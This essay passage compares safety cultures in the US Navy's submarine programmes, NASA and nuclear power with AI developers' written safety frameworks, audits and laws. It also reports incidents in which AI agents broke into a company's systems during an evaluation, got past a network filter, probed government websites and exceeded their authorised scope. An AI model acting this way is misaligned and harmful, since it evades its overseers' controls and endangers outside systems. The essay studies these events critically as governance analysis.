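SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The manual and a set of "boundary books" identify the structures, systems and components that SUBSAFE covers, so a worker can look up whether a particular valve is included. Eleven years after Sullivan's testimony, Eccles (2014), a retired rear admiral, described SUBSAFE's purpose in almost the same way in his talk *A Culture of Safety*.

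For each job on these parts, workers must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld form or a test result, signed by the person who did the work. Sullivan said that the Navy could not certify work that lacked this evidence, even if a skilled person had done it perfectly. The Navy keeps this evidence for the life of the submarine. If anyone later works on a certified part, the people who authorise, perform and certify the job must all sign for it.

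Boeing's removal record had much the same purpose, but at the Renton factory it depended on someone remembering to create it. The Navy could face the same problem if a worker opened a valve without telling anyone, so its auditors also inspect a sample of the installed equipment.

The Navy divides authority over a submarine among three groups:

- Programme managers run construction and maintenance, and answer for cost and schedule.
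- The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits the work.

Any of them can halt certification until they have resolved a problem. The separation is not complete, because the executive responsible for submarine programmes signs the certification for a new submarine. But before he signs, he must confirm that the other groups agree and must discuss any dissent.

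Auditors check each submarine before its sea trials. They also visit every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including contractors and the Navy's headquarters, to review its procedures and watch work in progress.

Once a year, staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. The recording gives people who joined decades later some sense of what the accident meant. Burke and colleagues found that engaging training helps most where hazards are severe, which offers some support for this approach, but Sullivan gave no evidence of how the sessions affect people's work. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea for each submarine's trials, so they share the risk of bad work.

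### The record since 1963

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, when Sullivan testified. It lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* omits *Scorpion* when it states that the Navy lost no submarine in the 48 years after SUBSAFE began.

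*Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan argued that the evidence pointed to causes the programme would not have addressed. But *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (Oxford University Press, 2014) describes the causes as unknown, so his conclusion is uncertain. The fall in losses is too large to dismiss as chance, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. The earlier average includes the primitive submarines of the First World War, and better designs might have reduced losses anyway.

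SUBSAFE also weakened in the 1980s. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full review, and the next year it set up the independent safety office. Audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components broke down. A group of senior engineers concluded that people had become complacent because of past success and had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 gave their review more urgency.

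The audits that the Navy had run since 1963 did not prevent this drift. But reviewers could recognise it because they had fixed requirements to check the work against, and the Navy acted before another submarine sank.

Staffing was a longer-term worry. In 1998, with its workforce shrinking and ageing, the command responsible for submarines began hiring young engineers while older ones were still there to train them. It hired more than 1,000, for a net gain of 300. Sullivan told Congress that further cuts still worried him.

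### How the nuclear submarine service trains its people

A separate programme, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion and puts more emphasis on choosing and training people. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He personally selected every member of his headquarters staff and every officer who entered the programme. Admiral Bowman, Rickover's third successor, told the House Science Committee that he still did the same (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*).

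Recruits to the technical staff at headquarters spend their first several months on an introductory course. They then spend two weeks at a working training reactor, where they can meet the kind of sailors whose lives will depend on their work. Next, they study nuclear engineering at a government laboratory for six months and watch work in a shipyard for three weeks. When they start their jobs, they attend another six months of seminars led by senior colleagues.

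Crews follow detailed procedures to the letter, a practice Bowman called "verbatim-but not blind-compliance". They must also give each other "forceful backup", from the youngest sailor to the commanding officer. The programme thus treats procedures as strict limits, as in the first of Dekker's two models, but expects its operators to understand them as experts do. Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender similarly argued in their 1995 study of nuclear submarines that the service's formal procedures worked because selection, training and shared experience had produced people who understood and cared about them.

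Naval Reactors also records why it adopted each technical requirement, so later staff can check whether the reason still holds. Long-serving staff hold much of the knowledge. The managers who reported directly to Bowman had worked in the programme for more than 25 years on average, and the law gives each director an eight-year term.

By 2003 the Navy's nuclear-powered ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. Bowman had an interest in presenting his own programme well, and he could not say which of its practices mattered most. He quoted Rickover's view that no single element was the key because each depended on the others. This may be true, but it is little help to an organisation that can copy only some of the elements.

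### What the *Columbia* investigators found

NASA was already studying the Navy when *Columbia* broke up in February 2003. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) dates the formation of a joint team to August 2002. Six weeks before the accident, NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) recommended that the agency consider hiring ahead of departures to retain knowledge, as the Navy had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) then compared NASA with both Navy programmes:

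| | Navy programmes | NASA's shuttle programme |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to requirements | SUBSAFE allows few, and the technical authority and safety office must approve them | Easier to obtain |
| Control of safety decisions | Separate from the managers who answer for cost and schedule | The shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety |
| Past accidents | Extensive training on the Navy's own losses and on *Challenger* | No training of new engineers or future managers built on past accidents |
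| Disagreement | Naval Reactors' leaders ask for minority opinions | Dissenting opinions had difficulty reaching the top |
| Money | SUBSAFE is relatively protected from budget pressure | The programme manager weighed safety against cost and schedule |

From 1996, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about NASA's *Challenger* accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had made much less use of the lessons from its own accidents. NASA had a system for recording lessons, but managers could choose whether to use it.

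The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that an independent technical authority should set safety requirements and decide when to waive them. Its third example was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The board reported that 2.9 per cent of the launches the corporation checked had failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The difference could also reflect the choice of rockets or how much the customers spent.

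The board studied NASA much more closely than it studied the Navy. In its first briefings, NASA said that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the investigators later found that this was untrue in practice. They might have found similar gaps in the Navy if they had spent as long looking, since the Navy's own reviewers found some in the 1980s. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what NASA lacked than of how well the Navy's methods worked.

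### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The power companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a panel that President Carter set up after the Three Mile Island accident had recommended it. INPO regularly sends teams to inspect each plant. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know the work but have not learned the habits of the plant they are inspecting. INPO also runs a system for accrediting the industry's training programmes.

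INPO also puts pressure on executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual conference where INPO shows chief executives a ranking of the industry in a closed session. An executive can dismiss a critical report as an inspector's opinion, but may find it harder to ignore a low ranking that the other chief executives have just seen.

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* gave the best-known account of why the companies cooperated. As the title suggests, each company's future depended on the others, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Rees presented the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. INPO's leaders told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill much the same in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

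INPO's leaders had an obvious interest in this explanation, and the companies were also under pressure from outside. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that any safety culture in the industry began with protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to identify the faults of individual plants. The accident also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement. Since all this happened while INPO was developing, it is hard to tell how much self-regulation improved safety. A co-chairman of the oil spill commission said that any similar body for the oil industry would have to work alongside strong federal regulation.

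### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking cooling water had eaten away nearly six inches of the metal vessel around the reactor. Dave Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, writes that about a quarter of an inch was left. If that layer had given way, the plant could have lost its cooling water quickly and had a worse accident than Three Mile Island.

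The damage developed over a long time in a plant subject to both INPO inspections and federal regulation. Lochbaum writes that managers repeatedly delayed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor quickly. Even if they did not know about the cavity, they were at fault for putting off the work that would have revealed it.

INPO treated Davis-Besse as a failure of culture, and in 2004 it published a new written code. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) sets out eight principles:

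1. Everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety.
2. Leaders show their commitment to safety.
3. People trust each other throughout the organisation.
4. Decisions put safety first.
5. Staff recognise that nuclear technology is special.
6. Staff question what they see and assume.
7. The organisation values learning.
8. Staff and outsiders constantly examine safety.

Each of INPO's eight principles comes with more specific descriptions of good practice. Some of these descriptions are close to rules, such as one that staff "do not proceed in the face of uncertainty". But most are goals in Hale and Swuste's sense, and an inspector cannot check for trust as directly as she can check a weld. INPO encouraged managers to compare the principles with their daily practice, but a manager who had just postponed an inspection to save money might still believe that his decisions put safety first.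 INPO later reworked the principles into a list of traits of a healthy safety culture.

The principles also differ from SUBSAFE on authority. INPO wanted a single line of command for safety and warned that oversight bodies and advisers must not undermine it. A single line makes it clear who is responsible, but it would not have helped at Davis-Besse if the people in that line were postponing the inspections. In that case, someone outside it needed the authority to insist on them.

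### Conditions for lasting norms

The commission on the oil spill also wanted to know what makes dangerous industries safer. In the chapter National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Safety is not proprietary*, it lists the right incentives, disciplined systems, committed leadership and effective training. The Navy and the nuclear industry suggest some more specific conditions:

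- The written requirements are definite enough for an outsider to tell whether staff have met them.
- Staff record their work, and inspectors compare both the records and the equipment with the requirements.
- Someone who does not answer for cost or schedule can refuse an exception or stop the work.
- New staff train for a long time under supervision and learn the reasons for the rules, often from past accidents.
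- Enough experienced people stay to teach them.
- Senior people lose something themselves when standards slip.

The Navy programmes meet all six conditions fairly well. Civil nuclear power meets them less evenly, since INPO's principles are vaguer than SUBSAFE's requirements. The list of conditions is drawn mainly from successes, so it has the same weakness as the Berkeley research. The failures at NASA and Davis-Besse partly test it, because NASA lacked an independent technical authority and managers at Davis-Besse could delay inspections. But neither case can show that all six conditions are necessary.

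A sceptic could say that the list matters less than the circumstances. The Navy and the power companies knew their main hazards, used fairly stable technology and faced little competition, which made it easier for them to be careful.

The US and Soviet navies were long-standing rivals, but their rivalry did not force them to take the same risks. Soviet submarines had at least 15 major accidents after 1963, each of which destroyed the submarine or seriously damaged its reactor. An account published by Oxford University Press attributes the American fleet's better record partly to more open communication, less concentrated power and Rickover's influence.

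The comparison also gives the sceptic some support, since SUBSAFE may have worked partly because the US Navy did not need to move faster. The Soviet Navy was behind and tried bold designs to catch up, such as the fast, deep-diving Alfa class, which proved so troublesome that the navy retired all but one in 1990. The US Navy, already ahead, made smaller changes to proven designs. Its submarines also had a simpler task, mainly to attack other submarines, while Soviet submarines needed to attack aircraft carriers as well.

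American submarine technology changed, though usually one part at a time. *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations* (Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, 2008) describes a "platform strategy" that let the Navy introduce new modules in its attack submarines. SUBSAFE also had to cover computer-controlled steering on the Seawolf and Virginia classes. But in remarks published by the Naval Submarine League, a speaker from the Navy's submarine missile programme said that it did well "with the familiar" and found new endeavours harder.

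The strongest part of the objection concerns the hazard. The Navy could write definite requirements because engineers knew what water pressure does to a pipe joint and could test one before a dive. When nobody understands a hazard well, as with the effect of cold on the O-rings, a definite limit may be wrong, and inspectors will enforce it anyway. An independent authority can still refuse to let work proceed until people understand the hazard better, and staff can still learn from earlier accidents why they should raise doubts.

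Davis-Besse shows that knowing about a hazard does not ensure safety either. Leaks and corrosion were familiar problems that inspectors could look for, but the plant's managers wanted to restart the reactor. Most American power companies had long held regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to a rival. Even so, one company had to pay for a longer shutdown, while an accident would have damaged the whole industry. Companies in direct competition would have even more reason to delay an inspection and less reason to share what they found.

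## AI developers' written safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete with each other, and they cannot yet measure their models' main hazards the way engineers can measure the pressure on a pipe joint. Many have still written down how they plan to handle those hazards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, other developers promised to publish their own. By the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, twelve companies had kept that promise and six had not.

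### Goals, processes and fixed actions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, covers four dangerous capabilities. The first is the ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help in making a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. The second is the ability to replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. The third is the ability to sabotage the work of people who rely heavily on the model. The fourth is the ability to automate research, especially in AI, and so speed up progress dramatically.

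The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It calls for safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas, and during development too if it reaches the "Critical" threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse, for automated AI research and, more tentatively, for models that might resist human control.

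The main provisions fall into the three kinds of rule that Hale and Swuste described:

| Provision | Kind of rule | What is left to judgement | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Action | What the report should conclude | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees | Action | Which employees | Not specified |
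| Anthropic's board and trust must approve a report that leans heavily on comparisons with rivals | Process | Whether the comparison plays a major role | Not specified |
| Anthropic makes a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it is clearly ahead of its rivals | Goal | Whether it is ahead, and how strong the argument is | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI tests its models against the High and Critical thresholds | Process | Whether the results show that a model has crossed one | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
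| OpenAI reduces the risk from a High model sufficiently before release | Goal | What is sufficient | Company leadership; a board committee can overrule it |
| Google DeepMind reviews the case for safety before it releases a model that has reached a critical level | Process | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Internal governance bodies |

The fixed actions mostly concern documents. Anyone can check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but whether a model is safe enough to release depends on what someone inside the company counts as "strong" or "sufficient". Anthropic says it found lists of required controls too rigid for future models and cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. These are reasonable grounds for using goal rules when a hazard is poorly understood, though such rules leave more to the judgement of the people who apply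 them.

Anthropic also separates authority less than the US Navy does in its submarine programme. The Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models and proposes changes to the text. The chief executive shares the final decision and is also responsible for the company's commercial results. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, normally hear of the decision afterwards. Staff can report a breach anonymously to someone other than the officer, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, but the policy gives them nothing like the deck sailor's authority to halt operations.

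Before version 3.4, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to read the full Risk Report. The company now promises the full text only to the group of at least 200, and a minimally redacted version to the rest. It cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth as reasons for the change. The need for secrecy may justify this, but more newcomers will now have to accept part of the reasoning without reading it.

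Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not binding. One goal was to build an internal method of getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results. The goal has some force because it was specific enough that the company could have missed it, although the company also chose the test and judged the result.

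### The pledge to pause

In the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the tests more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The safeguards were grouped into numbered "AI Safety Levels", each with its own standard for security and deployment.

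Anthropic had already relaxed some details of its policy. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had completed one set of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The first version had also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company dropped the exact figure because nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of insiders that its security standard had to protect against.

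Each change came with a public reason, and a three-day delay is trivial. But the O-ring engineers also gave reasons each time they widened what they would accept, so a published reason doesn't show whether a change is adaptation or drift. The number of revisions is little evidence either way, since Anthropic revised its policy eight times in just under three years, roughly the rate at which the Navy revised its early submarine rules.

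Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. The policy now requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
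- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither condition applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* said more bluntly that the company would not stop work on a dangerous model if a rival had already released a comparable or better one. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

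Anthropic defends the change with an argument about collective action:

1. The risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one of them pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on without them, the least careful developers will set the pace.
3. The developer that paused will also lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the rest.
4. A promise to pause regardless of the others could therefore make the world less safe.

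The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is plausible if a pause has no effect on rivals, but a leading company's pause might encourage regulators to act or make it easier for others to slow down. The third may be true, but the company has a strong interest in believing it. Every competitor can use the same argument, so each may carry on because the others do. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks against their rivals', and warned that standards could then weaken across the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

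Anthropic also said that its earlier hopes had been only partly fulfilled. It had wanted its policy to encourage similar ones elsewhere and to inform legislation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the company's review in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks, and two American states had written the idea into law. But developers still did not agree on how risky particular models were, and governments had moved slowly.

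Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise. He still thinks Anthropic broke a promise, because people had relied on the old text when making important decisions. He also thinks companies and governments will now find it harder to trust each other's commitments. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so in his view everything depends on whether outsiders trust the people in charge.

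The earlier promise was less absolute than some critics imply. Since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without comparable ones. But the footnote was easy to miss, and most readers had thought the promise was unconditional. The objection about trust holds even if the company's argument is right, because a promise is mainly useful when keeping it has become difficult. However, nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise under pressure.

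### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's April 2025 framework reserves this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

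On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began a limited release of Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers may use the model's full abilities.

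Later that month an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

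Measured against the April 2025 text, the framework required only some of these steps:

| Step | What prompted it | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger controls on internal work with Astra | Possible Critical capability | Yes, Critical models need safeguards during development |
| Two-week pause in training | The Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra | Unclear; the text calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level |
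| Classification of Astra as Critical | Its cyber capability | Yes |
| Limits on who can use its full abilities | The same | In part; OpenAI must protect against the risk but chooses how |
| September pause | An agent that got past a filter | No, no threshold covers such an incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No, the High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do |

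The framework affected how OpenAI handled a capability that the company had foreseen. But managers and researchers had no threshold to guide them when they decided how to respond to models that had already got around their limits. The framework mentions related dangers, such as models that undermine safeguards, but its plan for them was much less detailed. OpenAI also made these decisions under heavy public scrutiny, so they are weak evidence of what it would do without that scrutiny.

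Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI seems to have released a successor to the shelved model soon afterwards. The evidence is a headline about the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November 2026 and listed beside Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll, a Swedish site, is a weak source because it publishes AI-written articles checked by an editor.

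### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and Anthropic found this hard to judge for automated research. In February 2026 it decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It then redefined the threshold in version 3.0 of its safety framework, clarified it in April and revised it again in July.

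Under version 3.4, a company's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by *k* in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by *k*². In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, which multiplies effective scale by 9. Doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

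Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling what researchers produce, since twice the effort need not bring twice the progress. Applying the threshold also requires judgement, because someone must estimate what the normal rate would have been and how much of the difference is due to automation. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly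 as a year earlier.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's stock market flotation. An earlier filing had stated that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic based its new decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment covered a single model while the filing considered where the research was heading.

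Crossing the threshold triggered the two conditional duties to delay and required Anthropic to have an outsider review any Risk Report with significant redactions, but it did not automatically stop anything. Under Version 2.2, crossing a similar threshold had required the company to put safeguards in place before going further. The February revision therefore made a practical difference within nine months, although Anthropic's safeguards might also have satisfied the old rule.

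On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay in an essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as the second part of one he had published in September. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. It would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to build systems that protect its models from theft. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

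Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety risk had caused it. The policy permits such a delay, but his explanation does not suggest that either of the two conditions had forced one. In February the company had dropped a duty to pause, yet in November it chose to slow down. This is some evidence that people at Anthropic cared about safety beyond what the text required. The test was fairly easy, though, since the delay was short and the chief executive set its length. Amodei described such delays as costly, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

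### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed what the frameworks commit companies to do. They drew 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Two researchers first scored the frameworks on a scale from 0 per cent for no mention of a practice to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed the scores. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

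| Company | Overall score | Score for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would have scored three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where other industries offer many examples to follow. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored nothing for internal audit, and at least half scored nothing for making a senior executive responsible for risk. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept.

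The ranking depends heavily on the method. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5, partly because it also counted what companies did outside their frameworks. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in the ranking. The study assessed Anthropic's version 2.2, which still contained the old pledge. Version 3.0 might have lost marks for allowing discretion over pauses and gained some for its Risk Reports.

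One set of governance criteria concerns risk culture. Stelling and colleagues read no internal documents and observed nobody at work, so they could score only what a framework contains about culture. A company could earn marks for a paragraph that encourages staff to speak up, even if those who do so lose their influence, while a careful company that had written nothing would earn none. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that promises and practice can differ, and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework.

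### What the law adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about culture. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for serious risks. The code suggests several signs of such a culture: leaders explain the framework to staff; staff can challenge decisions about risk; risk assessors are independent enough and have no incentive to play risks down; and anonymous surveys show that employees feel able to raise concerns and know how to.

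These are goals, like the nuclear industry's principles after Davis-Besse, and a regulator will find most of them hard to verify. The survey is an exception, though it has the usual limits of safety-culture surveys. The AI Act gave the European Commission power to enforce the underlying duties from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from those for general-purpose models.

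Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The sum is small compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November. Such a law may also discourage clear promises, because a company that commits to less is less likely to violate its framework.

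Companies can limit their legal exposure by keeping a compliance document separate from their broader safety policy. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to other documents. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, considers the compliance document weaker and objects that it contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. If he is right, the company may be legally bound by the narrower document while the public pays attention to the broader one.

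SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they reasonably believe that its work poses a serious danger and report it to the authorities or to someone with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell whoever uses it how the report was handled. These protections give some staff the outside support that the British train drivers had from the signaller. But they do not cover everyone who might notice a problem, and they do not give employees the power to stop a training run.

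The law's future is uncertain. In 2026, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill.

### Proposals for outside audits

Outsiders cannot easily tell from what a company publishes whether it follows its framework. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent experts check developers' claims using confidential information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it makes safety decisions and, from time to time, its safety culture. Auditors would need to see governance records and interview staff.

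The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can give:

- Level 1, the best of current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly concerns a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for developers of the most capable models.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
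- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, as surgical checklists can. They also want to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and propose an official body to oversee the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from more demand for audits. The proposal draws on financial auditing and product testing, but nobody has yet shown that audits make AI development safer.

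METR's review of Anthropic gives some idea of what is already possible. METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and other internal data, and it used its freedom to disagree with the company publicly. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details could help competitors move faster.

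Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only procedural compliance. The reviewer can check whether the company published a report on time and sent it to the right people. The Navy's submarine auditors also look at the work itself. An equivalent audit of an AI company would follow one decision about a model from the first worrying test result to release, and ask the junior staff involved whether they had doubts and what happened if they raised them.

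## Whether AI developers have the practice that written codes depend on

AI developers' frameworks leave the hardest decisions to the judgement of staff, so these frameworks need the kinds of support that the Navy's submarine programmes have. Five seem to matter most: experienced people who practise the norm, training for newcomers, a shared moral understanding of safety, learning from failure, and independent inspection. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff have spoken out most. Outsiders know much less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

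### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models. He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, so he knew its written rules well. But he wrote that the discussion had to go deeper than specific rules or new laws, and that the real problem was the company's culture.

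Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. In a radio interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots, but he thought that agents, which act in the world by themselves, needed much more rigour. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that the practice "guarantees periodic failures". He blamed the extreme confidence of people who had succeeded by being confident and who expected to solve each problem when it came.

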